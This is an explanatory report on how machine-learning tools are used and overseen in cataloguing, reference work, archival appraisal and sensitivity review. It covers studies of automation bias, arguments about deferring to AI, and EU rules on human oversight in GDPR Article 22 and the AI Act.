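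Subject headings were difficult for the software to assign partly because it had few examples of each. The 23,000 books had about 26,000 different headings, and only about 1,800 of these appeared three or more times. Software that learns only from examples was unlikely to assign the other 93 per cent correctly, and could not assign headings that did not appear at all.

Saccucci and Potter (2024) report in *Exploring Computational Description* that the Library supplied 119,823 e-books for the second phase. The best results came from a language model by the French company Mistral that the contractor trained further on about 1,600 of the Library's records and tested on another 400. The model got most fields right about 80 per cent of the time, and subject fields 46 per cent of the time.

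That 46 per cent is not necessarily better than the 26 per cent in the table. Accuracy in the second phase was the share of the model's predictions that exactly matched the original record, so it did not reflect headings the model left out. If a cataloguer assigned five headings and the model predicted two, one of which matched, its accuracy would be 50 per cent, but its recall would be 20 per cent and its F-score 29 per cent. The subject fields also include people and places, which may be easier to recognise than topics.

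In August 2025 Saccucci and Potter said that the models still fell short of the threshold for full automation, and the Library's project page says that no current tool is good enough to run without review. A third phase, which began in August 2024, was designed to test the software in real cataloguing work. Today's best systems would probably do better than the older models in the published results, but cataloguers would still disagree about which headings are right.

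### Accuracy when cataloguers disagree

Studies cited by the Library of Congress found that expert cataloguers often agree exactly on subjects only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent threshold makes sense for a control number, which has one right answer, but the Library's own cataloguers would fall well short of it if the Library scored their subject headings against a colleague's.

A model with a score of 46 per cent is not necessarily as good as a cataloguer. When two cataloguers differ, both may have chosen useful headings, but a model's mismatches could be useless, so someone has to examine them. In the first phase, reviewers accepted many headings that did not match the original record, and most books received at least one heading that was correct or acceptable.

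Second-phase reviewers rated each suggestion as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and left about 250 comments on the wrong ones. Some headings lacked a place name, or named a place that covered only part of the book. Others had the right parts in the wrong order. A sample record for the book *TV Socialism* includes "Television broadcasting—History—20th century—Europe, Eastern", but the Library's rules put the place before the history. A reader could easily understand the heading, but it fails an exact comparison.

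*Leave the Judgment to Me*, an essay by a working cataloguer, gives an example of how much a score can leave out. In May 2025 the cataloguer catalogued a book about conservation and Indigenous sovereignty around the Salween Peace Park in Myanmar. They decided the book was not really about the park, because someone looking for information on the park would find little of use in it. They assigned nine headings, on subjects such as land tenure, protected areas and conservation. An AI tool then suggested six headings and listed the park first.

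None of the tool's six headings exactly matches any of the cataloguer's nine, so the tool would score zero. But its "Indigenous people—Land tenure—Myanmar" means the same as the cataloguer's "Indigenous peoples—Land tenure—Burma", and software could correct the wording by looking up the approved forms. The disagreement over the park is more serious, because no list of approved terms can settle whether the book is about it. Another cataloguer might reasonably have included it. The essay's author expects colleagues to quibble with the nine headings and regrets not having considered "Autonomy".

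### How libraries use suggestions

The National Library of Finland developed Annif, which combines several methods of subject indexing. A library trains it on documents that people have already indexed, and it then produces a ranked list of subjects for a new document. The Finnish library offers it through an online service, Finto AI. The German National Library has used Annif since April 2022 in an "indexing machine" that assigns subject groups automatically. Annif can therefore aid a cataloguer's decision or replace it, depending on how a library uses it.

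The form of the vocabulary affects how well such software performs. Library of Congress headings join several parts into one string, such as "Art, Renaissance—Italy—Florence", and an error in any part makes the whole string wrong. If software got each of three parts right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the full string right only 51 per cent of the time. Saccucci and Potter ask whether separate headings for topic, place and period would suit machine learning better.

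*Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings* (Miller, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that used a language model for a narrower task. Miller's program checks whether a heading obeys the rules for combining terms. Ordinary code applies the rules where it can, and the model answers only specific questions that would otherwise require a list too long to compile, such as whether a term names an art form limited to one period. The program could catch a string like the one for *TV Socialism*, but it cannot tell whether a valid heading suits the book.

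The Library of Congress has also tested software in its cataloguing editor that suggests subject headings from similar books, which its cataloguers already look up by hand. According to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026), staff converted 20.3 million records into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for records with similar content. When a new record has no subject headings, the software finds the closest existing records and suggests their headings.

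The Library says the method carries no risk of invented headings, because it uses only real records. But a real heading can still be wrong for the book, and cataloguers may find it harder to reject than an invented one, since it looks right and a colleague once used it. The software compares descriptions such as summaries and tables of contents, not whole books, so a misleading publisher's summary could also cause it to suggest the wrong headings.

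Other libraries already use automated suggestions in their everyday work. Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter* describes an update to OCLC's cataloguing software that suggests subject headings and class numbers based on the hundreds of millions of records that libraries share. If cataloguers accept a poor suggestion and add the record to the shared database, they could make the same suggestion more likely next time.

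### What cataloguers say about suggestions

The Library's cataloguers who took part in the testing were curious and open-minded about machine learning, though Saccucci had expected cataloguers there to be uneasy about it. They gave the quality of the suggestions mixed reviews. They liked seeing the approved headings and the existing catalogue record beside a suggestion, and did not much like automatic summaries of the book. Only about a dozen cataloguers took part, and those who tried the prototypes were volunteers, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. Schumann and colleagues report that many library staff worry about their jobs.

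It is also unclear whether suggestions save time. One person told Schumann and colleagues that AI might create more work for a while. *Leave the Judgment to Me* expresses doubt that it would help at all, because a cataloguer has to check every proposed heading and still look for missing ones.

The same author suspects that starting from the tool's list would have made the subject work on the Salween book "too superficial". This is a plausible account of automation bias, but it remains a guess because the author chose the headings before seeing the list. In *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, by contrast, a cataloguer found such a tool useful for science and engineering theses that were beyond their knowledge. Several MEDLINE indexers also used suggestions in this way. In both cases, people who don't know the subject may not recognise a poor suggestion.

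None of these studies measured automation bias. The Library of Congress asked cataloguers to judge the software's headings and say whether the prototypes helped. Its published results do not compare the headings cataloguers choose with and without suggestions.

An experiment could test whether suggested headings cause errors, even though cataloguers disagree about how to catalogue a book. Researchers would give two groups the same books and show suggestions to only one group. Some lists of suggestions would include a plausible but unsuitable heading, and others would leave out an important topic. If the group with suggestions used the unsuitable heading or missed the topic more often, the suggestions would be the likely cause. The researchers would need agreement only on the errors they had planted, not on a single correct record for each book.

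### Reference work

Some of reference librarians' work is now checking what AI systems have found. Tatarian (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, tested six chat tools against PubMed, the free search service for MEDLINE. Each tool received a standard academic request and a standard clinical request, three times each. The share of invented citations ranged from none for OpenEvidence, a medical tool, to more than 80 per cent for ChatGPT. Most of the real articles the tools cited were relevant.

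The test was small, and Tatarian submitted the study in August 2025, so the 80 per cent figure is not a guide to current systems. Inconsistency may matter more for thorough research. Most of the tools gave very different citations when asked the same question again, so another researcher could not repeat the search. Tatarian concludes that the tools may be adequate for finding a few articles but cannot replace databases for systematic reviews.

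A librarian can catch an invented citation fairly easily by searching for the title. To check whether a real article supports the claim attached to it, someone has to read the article. Omissions take the most work to find, as they do in indexing. A list with no invented citations may therefore look more trustworthy than it is.

The Library of Congress tried a search method in which a language model turns a research question into a "phantom record" for an imaginary book, with a title, summary and subject headings. The software then looks for the real records most like it and shows only those. Readers therefore can't receive a citation to a book that doesn't exist, though they may still miss relevant books.

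Librarians also teach people to search and to judge what they find. In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an editorial for a medical librarians' journal, Kraft (2026) argues that handing too much thinking to AI threatens learning, and that health librarians are well placed to lead the response. Kraft proposes that authors considering AI ask whether the rules allow it, whether they can verify the output, and whether they will disclose that they used it. The case for verification is strong, but someone who has only ever asked a chatbot may not know how to verify its answer, so librarians still need to teach ordinary searching, including how to use a controlled vocabulary.

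### Who controls the work

Kraft's statement that librarians should lead is partly a claim to what sociologists call jurisdiction, a profession's recognised right to do a kind of work and to judge how well others do it. Andrew Cox, who studies information work at the University of Sheffield, applied the theory of the professions to AI in *How artificial intelligence might change academic library work* (2023). In these terms, a profession can hand over tasks without losing control if it still sets the standards. Professional cataloguers kept much of their control when assistants took over copy cataloguing, because they still wrote the rules and the original records.

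AI could weaken that control. Saccucci and Potter write that most libraries, archives and museums lack the expertise to build their own tools and have to rely on suppliers, who typically do not disclose details of their models or training data. OCLC lets each library decide which suggestions its cataloguers see, and the cataloguers can reject them. But a library that can't examine the model may never learn why the model keeps suggesting the wrong heading.

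The Library of Congress kept more control by setting its own threshold, having its cataloguers judge the output, and requiring the contractor to document the data and models. This took new expertise. People told Schumann and colleagues that cataloguers now need to understand the basics of machine learning and be able to evaluate its results, and one admitted that they had not known at first what machine learning meant. This work could be more demanding than much of the cataloguing it replaces, but a library needs fewer people to test software than to catalogue every book.

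Judging suggested headings also depends on the older skill of finding them, because a reviewer has to know what better headings the vocabulary offers, and cataloguers learn this largely by searching it themselves. At the Library of Congress, a mentor or supervisor reviews trainees' records, but might not notice what a trainee has failed to learn if the records were built from good suggestions. Established cataloguers review their own records, so if one of them accepts a bad suggestion, other libraries may copy the record before anyone else checks it.

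## Appraisal, description and sensitivity review in archives

A cataloguer can correct a bad subject heading whenever somebody notices it, but mistakes in an archive are often permanent. Most of an archive's records exist nowhere else, so an archivist who discards a letter usually can't get it back. An archivist also can't undo the release of a letter that names a secret informant once people have read it.

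Appraisal means deciding which records to keep. Archivists describe the records they keep so that people can find and understand them. Sensitivity review means checking records for personal, confidential or otherwise restricted content before release. In the UK, government departments do much of the appraisal and sensitivity review before they transfer records to The National Archives.

All of this work depends on context. An email in a ministry's files that reads only "Fine by me" is worthless if it answers a question about lunch, but it may be the only evidence that a minister approved a deal if it answers a request to sign a contract. *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection* (Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues, 2022) lists some usual grounds for keeping a record, such as its value to its creators and to others, and the cost of preserving it.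 It adds that archivists shape what a society remembers, so a biased choice can erase a community from that society's history.

### More records than people can read

The UK's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, had an old digital repository of about 12 million documents, according to the government guidance *AI Insights* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review* estimates that one person can review up to 200,000 documents a year. At that rate, the repository would have taken one reviewer 60 years, with only about half a minute for each document. Email is especially hard to review because an account mixes official business with lunch plans and newsletters. Australian government agencies held 1,028,246 terabytes of digital information in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records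 Work*.

If people can't read everything, the alternatives to machine-aided review are to skip review or close the records. A department that deletes an old drive unread loses whatever was valuable on it, and an archive that publishes one unread may expose the people it mentions. Closing a collection avoids both risks, but it keeps historians and citizens from finding out what officials did. Jaillant and Caputo (2022), in *Unlocking digital archives*, say that the vast majority of born-digital collections, those that began as computer files, are closed. They consider it unethical for publicly funded archives to close whole collections indefinitely.

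Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, notes that UK tribunals have allowed public bodies to refuse requests from members of the public for particular documents because redacting the documents would take too much work.

### Appraisal

The Cabinet Office had too few labelled files to train an appraisal tool that learns from examples, so its team listed words and phrases common in important documents, and others common in worthless ones, and gave each a weight. The software takes each file's title, folder path, type, dates and any readable text, then scores the file by how often the listed terms appear. A term counts for more if it is rare in the collection or appears in a short text such as a title. The team chooses the score at which the software recommends deletion.

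Nobody checks the recommendations one by one. The team tests the software on a random sample of files that people have already labelled, and adjusts it until it wrongly recommends deleting fewer than 1 per cent. An archivist can then examine a report of the proposed deletions, and the official responsible for the department's records approves them by email. In July 2022 the office permanently deleted 1,663,180 files in this way.

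The Cabinet Office puts the software's error rate at under 0.6 per cent and that of human reviewers at about 1 per cent. If 0.6 per cent of the deleted files had value, the office lost about 10,000 records worth keeping. The seriousness of that loss depends on how many valuable records there were to begin with. When most files are worthless, even a low error rate can mean losing a large share of the valuable ones.

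Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 files are worth keeping, and the software recommends deleting 60,000 files, including 500 of the valuable ones. Those 500 mistakes are 0.5 per cent of all the files and 0.8 per cent of the deletions, so the software passes the test on either count, even though half of the valuable records are lost. The Cabinet Office found that at most 1 per cent of the files of the types it normally deletes have value. For those types, software that deleted everything would come close to passing.

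A better test would measure the share of valuable records that survive, but it would need a much larger sample or one deliberately filled with valuable records. The Cabinet Office suggests sampling 1,000 files from a very large collection. If 1 per cent of the files have value, that sample would contain only about ten valuable files.

Archivists are most likely to miss the software's errors on records whose wording doesn't show their importance. When the software can't read a file's contents, it relies on the title and folder. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a PDF called "RE inv: August workshop", which the software would recommend deleting. That is probably right for an invitation, but a scan of the only notes from the workshop could have the same title. An archivist looking down a list of thousands of titles would have little reason to open it.

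*AI Insights* suggests another method, in which a language model summarises a whole folder and an archivist uses the summary to decide whether to keep the folder. This saves far more reading, but a summary of 5,000 mostly routine emails could easily leave out the one that matters, and the archivist would find out only by opening the folder. The guidance recommends thorough testing, partly because language models sometimes invent things.

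### Description

Software can also draft descriptions. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* suggest using it to propose titles, dates, short summaries and keywords, and to group records into series. Archivists should review all of these suggestions and not treat them as authoritative.

Archivists can check a date or a name against the record itself. Missing context is harder to notice because the evidence for it is somewhere else. Software might describe a photograph as "a group of men outside a factory". The description is accurate, and an archivist with 500 more to check may well approve it. But if the photograph came from a police file on a strike, a historian needs to know who took it and why, and the picture doesn't show that. Grouping records by subject can cause a similar loss. If software groups emails about the same contract from two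 offices, a reader may no longer be able to tell which office knew about a problem first.

Software trained on old descriptions can also reproduce their prejudices. In focus groups reported in *So how do we balance all of these needs?* (Cushing and Osti, 2022), one archivist worried about training software on records written 70 years ago and never revised.

Still, description is the safest of these tasks to automate, because someone can correct a poor description as long as the record survives. Many records have no description of their own. Some archives describe records only in groups to reduce backlogs, so without a machine-written description, even a mediocre one, a photograph may have only the label on its box.

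### Sensitivity review

Freedom of information laws make government records open by default, with exemptions for matters such as personal information and international relations. FCDO Services, which reviews the UK Foreign Office's files, developed a set of rules for each exemption. Its software marks passages that may be sensitive and notes which exemption might apply. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes a language model for finding internal government deliberations, which American agencies may withhold. The model runs on local computers because governments typically don't want to send potentially sensitive documents to an outside company.

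Rules and models have trouble with information that is sensitive only in some circumstances. A named person's salary is usually private, but a director's may be public. A medical detail may matter less if the patient died long ago. The tools can miss even names and addresses. Chen cites a system reported to find 98 per cent of sensitive details in a prepared test, but also a study in which tools found only 67 per cent in real clinical settings. Another study found that such tools were more likely to miss names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people, so errors that reviewers overlook would expose these groups more than others.

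As with the prescribing software, reviewers are most likely to miss an error when the software gives no warning. Marks on other passages may also draw the reviewer's attention away from a sensitive one that the software missed.

### The Glasgow experiment

*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes a University of Glasgow experiment on how sensitivity predictions affect reviewers. Eight people with a background in politics or international relations, none of them expert reviewers, each judged 60 real government documents after an hour's training. They highlighted any personal information they found and any material that could harm international relations. The team's shorter 2019 paper, *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*,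 covers the same experiment.

The documents came in three batches of 20, each with five sensitive ones. For one batch, the reviewers had no help. For another, the screen showed predictions from a simulated classifier, which correctly labelled three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the other 15. For the last batch, the predictions always matched the judgement of an expert from a government department.

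| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents identified | Other documents judged correctly | Reviewing speed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68.3% | 151 |
| Imperfect | 57.5% | 80.0% | 260 |
| Perfect | 85.0% | 77.5% | 244 |

Without predictions, the reviewers' balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. Balanced accuracy is the average, for each batch, of the percentages of sensitive and non-sensitive documents judged correctly. With the imperfect predictions, it rose to 0.69 and reviewing speed rose by 72 per cent.

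These gains are large but may be exaggerated. Each batch contained different documents, and every reviewer saw the same 20 without predictions. If those 20 were harder, the predictions would look more helpful than they were. They were also shorter, averaging 427 words compared with 517 in the imperfect batch. Recording a judgement and writing a comment takes some time however short the document is, so reviewers would get through fewer words per minute on short ones.

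The reviewers also did not improve on the accuracy of the imperfect classifier, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on its own, though they highlighted the sensitive passages, which the classifier could not do. When given perfect predictions, they still missed 15 per cent of the sensitive documents and wrongly marked 22.5 per cent of the others as sensitive. Some of these apparent errors may have been reasonable disagreements, because only one expert had judged each document and earlier work found only moderate agreement between experts.

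McDonald and colleagues do not report how often reviewers followed a wrong prediction, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The imperfect classifier missed two sensitive documents, and eight reviewers judged each one, making 16 decisions. If the reviewers accepted correct warnings as often as they did in the batch with a perfect classifier, they recognised the missed documents in only about three of those decisions. At their unaided rate, they would have recognised them in about five. This may indicate omission errors, but there were very few decisions and the documents in the two batches differed.

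The speed results are consistent with this. Reviewers worked faster when they agreed with a prediction. They were 16 per cent slower than without predictions when they judged a document harmless but the classifier had labelled it sensitive. That difference could be due to chance, but the warning may have prompted them to look again. A wrong "not sensitive" label gives no such prompt, and a reviewer who accepts it may finish sooner and appear more efficient.

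The screen also showed the classifier's confidence scores, but reviewers were not clearly more likely to agree with predictions that had high scores. The researchers had assigned the scores largely at random, so reviewers were right not to rely on them.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, give them predictions, and save the experts for the riskier documents. The experiment supports giving novices predictions if novices do the work. It doesn't show that they would do it well enough, since with imperfect predictions they still missed 17 of 40 chances to identify a sensitive document. The experts worked without predictions, so their results with them might be quite different.

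Faster reading would not solve the problem of volume either. At 151 words a minute, one person would need about 55,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to review a million 500-word documents. At 260 words a minute, the review would still take about 32,000 hours. To open collections with many millions of documents, archives will probably have to let software clear some of them without anyone reading them. The experiment doesn't show how safe that would be, because a person reviewed every document in it.

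### Trials at national archives

National archives are now trying such tools, though many government bodies have barely begun. NARA, the US national archives, lists a pilot that searches presidential email by meaning rather than by exact words, and another that finds and redacts documents for freedom of information requests. The UK's National Archives has investigated AI for catalogue summaries, appraisal and sensitivity review, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Archives*. iTnews' *National Archives identifies four "areas of interest" for AI* reports that the National Archives of Australia hoped to finish trials of a shortlist of tools by the end of 2026.

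Chen asked 44 UK public authorities about redaction, and only one was actively using AI for it. Half said they had no formal redaction policy, which would make it hard to judge whether software was following the rules. The information management teams of most UK departments reported a lack of digital skills, according to The National Archives' *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025).

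*Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study of AI for government archives, reports a proposal from John Sheridan of the UK's National Archives to pass records through a series of sieves. Simple tools would filter the records first, more sophisticated models would follow, and experts would review the most valuable material that remained. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but however skilled they are, they can't correct a mistake about a record they never see, such as the "Fine by me" email if the first sieve discards it as trivial. Someone would also have to check samples of what each sieve removed.

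### What archivists think, and what nobody has measured

Cushing and Osti held four online focus groups with 16 volunteers who worked in archives and digital preservation, and asked most of them about an imagined project to describe a photograph collection with AI. Participants thought AI could help, but expected to spend time checking its output and worried about who would maintain it. One said it should assist professionals but "never override" them. Several compared AI to digitisation in the 1990s, when managers saw the new technology as the answer to everything and archivists had to fit the extra work around their existing duties.

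These views help explain why archivists might resist a tool or insist on reviewing everything it produces. But most participants were discussing a hypothetical case, and people who intend to check carefully may no longer do so after a year of mostly correct suggestions.

Training is the usual recommendation. Cushing and Osti describe InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project that aims to teach computational skills to students and professionals and study AI in archives around the world. Bayeck and colleagues, who drew on a webinar with 81 participants, decided against a single set of guidelines because institutions differ too much. They advise archivists to ask first whether they need AI, agree on how to measure success, and experiment with a small set of records.

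Bayeck and colleagues also say that archivists need to develop trust in AI. Jaillant and Rees interviewed archivists, officials and researchers for *Applying AI to digital archives*, and they treat mistrust as a barrier to using AI. Mistrust can keep useful tools out of archives, but trust is only helpful if it matches how often the tool is wrong. Archivists who experiment on a few easy records may come to trust the tool too much. A better experiment would include records that the tool gets wrong, so that archivists learn where it fails.

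None of this research measured whether archivists lose skill. The Glasgow experiment compared people with and without predictions over two weeks, but did not test whether using predictions changed how well people reviewed alone. The Cabinet Office's tool depends on the experience of records managers, who know which words mark an important document because they have read many files. The team has to revise the word list for each collection and as language changes. A new archivist who only checks samples might never learn enough to revise it, but this missed learning is so far only a prediction.

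It is also unclear how much skill the Cabinet Office's archivists had to lose. Before they used the tool, they had appraised paper files and had never reviewed digital documents on a large scale.

### Can paradata reveal careless approval?

Archivists use the word *paradata* for a record of who processed information, with which tool, how, and with what result. The Cabinet Office keeps a similar record, saving the code, the list of terms and a report of the deleted files so that it can later explain why it deleted a particular file. *AI Insights* recommends recording the date, title and reason for each deletion, the software version and the test results.

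According to the Cabinet Office, human reviewers often recorded no reasons for destroying paper files. Good paradata would improve on this. A historian in 2050 could see that the software recommended deleting a file because its title contained certain words, and that an official approved. But the historian could not check whether the recommendation was right, because the file would no longer exist, and could not tell whether the official had looked at the list of recommended deletions before approving it.

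More detailed paradata could help with the second question. The Glasgow system recorded when reviewers opened each document and when they saved a judgement. Someone who cleared a 3,000-word report in ten seconds did not read it. A longer time is weaker evidence of how carefully the reviewer read, because they may have been doing something else.

A reviewer's history of corrections is also informative, but only if the archive has measured the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a reviewer approves 5,000 of its suggestions unchanged, about 100 errors have probably gone through, which is strong evidence of uncritical acceptance.

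Written reasons are useful only if the reviewer wrote them. *AI Insights* suggests that software could give officials a summary of a folder and a reason for deleting it, and that the department might keep a summary and justification afterwards. If the official accepts the software's text, the paradata will contain a clear, sensible explanation that no person thought through, and a later reader might take it as a sign of careful review.

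Reviewers can check whether a deletion was rightly approved only while the files still exist. A department could set aside a random sample of the files it was about to delete, keep them for a year, and ask an archivist who had not seen the software's recommendations to appraise them. The department would have to hold some personal information for longer, but it could learn what it was losing before it deleted more files.

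## Agency, responsibility and the law on human oversight

An official who approves a file's deletion only because the software recommended it may still have made the right decision. Some philosophers argue that the official has nevertheless lost something, or has failed to do what the job required. Whether they are right affects who deserves blame for mistakes and what the law should require of supervisors.

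### The case against deferring

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish negligence from deference, which is the paper's main subject. A negligent supervisor follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it, while a deferential supervisor has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway, because they give its answer more authority than their own.

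In one of its examples, an experienced radiologist uses software that classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. She concludes that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because she thinks the software is more likely to be right.

Jovchevski and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that people like this radiologist act autonomously, that is, on beliefs and values of their own. The first and simplest is that she acts against her own belief about the nodule. They accept that this applies only if she is confident in that belief, since a less confident radiologist could trust the software more than herself without contradiction. Second, autonomy requires the ability to revise one's beliefs, and someone who keeps deferring after seeing the software fail repeatedly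 may no longer be using that ability. Third, her hospital may have taught her to defer. If she has to justify every disagreement with the software at length, and gets less and less practice at judging scans herself, she may stop seeing herself as entitled to decide.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that the radiologist has a moral duty to exercise judgement, drawing on the debate about autonomous weapons. Opponents of these weapons say that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it ends, so a person must weigh the decision and answer for it. A radiologist who says "the software is usually right" gives a reason to trust the software without saying anything about this patient's nodule. Jovchevski and colleagues think that is not enough when someone's basic interests are at stake. They find an error made this way more troubling than the same error made by a machine openly authorised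 to decide alone.

### When deference is reasonable

People defer to experts every day. When a patient takes a tablet because a doctor prescribed it, few would say that the patient has given up their autonomy, since deciding whom to trust is itself a use of judgement.

The radiologist may not be contradicting herself. Suppose she classifies 80 per cent of nodules correctly, the software classifies 95 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The software alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of cases, and she alone is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent. When they disagree, the software is therefore right 19 times out of 23, or 83 per cent of the time. If she knows these figures, she can consistently think that the nodule looks suspicious and that it is probably benign.

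The software is still wrong in about one disagreement in six, which could easily justify another scan rather than sending the patient home. Someone has to decide how much risk of a missed cancer is acceptable, and the software's accuracy doesn't settle that. Radiologists could agree, for example, that every smoker with a spiky nodule gets a follow-up scan, whatever the software recommends. People exercise a good deal of agency when they set such standards, test the software and choose which cases it may handle, even though they don't decide each case. But they are often not the people who supervise the software. A clerk who approves proposals all day under a threshold her manager chose gains no agency from that choice.

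Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check. They object to deferring despite evidence that the machine is wrong in the case at hand. In their best example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data included too few people with this kind of income, but defers because the system is usually accurate. This is unreasonable, even if the applicant later defaults, because the officer has a specific reason to think that the system's general record is a poor guide to this applicant.

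Elsewhere, however, they judge deference by its results. In the pathology experiment, they count a change from a right answer to a wrong one as biased deference, but not a change from wrong to right, although the experts may have reasoned the same way in both cases. The experts had also given their own estimates two weeks earlier and may have forgotten them, so the experiment can't show that they knowingly overrode their own judgement.

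The paper cites a game by Klingbeil and colleagues that is better evidence that people do this. Players saw a stranger's past choices and decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they got no advice, and 44 per cent did when they got advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

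The argument from autonomy is weak against someone who has good evidence that the machine is more accurate. The argument from duty is stronger because it depends on the person's job. A patient has no duty to check the doctor's reasoning, but a hospital that employs a radiologist to check the software relies on her to do it. If she always defers to the software, the patient wrongly believes that a doctor has judged the scan, even when the software is right.

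### Authority on paper

Blaming a supervisor for deferring is fair only if she could have done otherwise. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, and do not count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it or if the contrary evidence was too hard to reach in practice.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a passage quoted in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions.

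In a case described by the EDPS, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the algorithm. The way the system presented its results made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

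An adviser in one of these offices might meet a 50-year-old warehouse worker whom the algorithm has put in the category with the least support, partly because of a two-year gap in his work history. He spent those years caring for his mother and also earned a forklift licence, which the data don't include. If the adviser, who has ten minutes for the meeting, accepts the category, the worker misses out on a training place and the file shows that the adviser approved the decision.

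To work out who is responsible, we can ask what each person knew and could have changed. If the man mentioned his licence and the adviser ignored it, she deserves some of the blame. But her manager had told her not to change categories, the employment service had set her workload, and the people who commissioned the system had accepted a screen that didn't explain its results. An inquiry that stopped at her approval would leave the next adviser in the same position. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes in procedures, workload and design instead.

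The idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse every supervisor. If the adviser had an hour for each person and her manager's support, but still approved everything without reading it, most of the blame would be hers. A supervisor and a company can also share responsibility. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising.

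Supervisors can also use the machine to protect themselves from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were good at predicting behaviour. These doubters still preferred to use the tools because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

### The people decided about

Most writing on oversight is about the professional who uses the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, asks instead whether the person subject to a decision has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it. For example, an imagined jobseeker has a human approval on his file, but nobody has considered why he is out of work.

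According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have thought about each case and usually agreed, or they may have approved the recommendations without thinking. A victim could not tell which from an officer's signature alone.

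People generally want both an accurate decision and a judgement of their own case, and these can conflict. If human reviewers made a lender's decisions less accurate, many applicants might prefer the software to decide alone. Human judgement is most useful when someone knows something the data leave out, as the jobseeker did. He would have gained more from explaining himself to someone who could change the decision than from a routine signature. A right of appeal could give him that chance, but he would need to know an algorithm was involved and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

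### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

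Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it takes place without human intervention. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone give token approval to every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

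Article 22 of the GDPR could still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft by member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed their position on reforming the GDPR on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text continues to apply.

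### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the company that develops the system (the provider), which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its supervisors to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 calls "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The provider can build the measures that make this oversight possible into the system or specify them for the organisation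 that uses it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a system's deployer, the organisation that uses it, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. If a system in one of the listed high-risk uses makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it does so.

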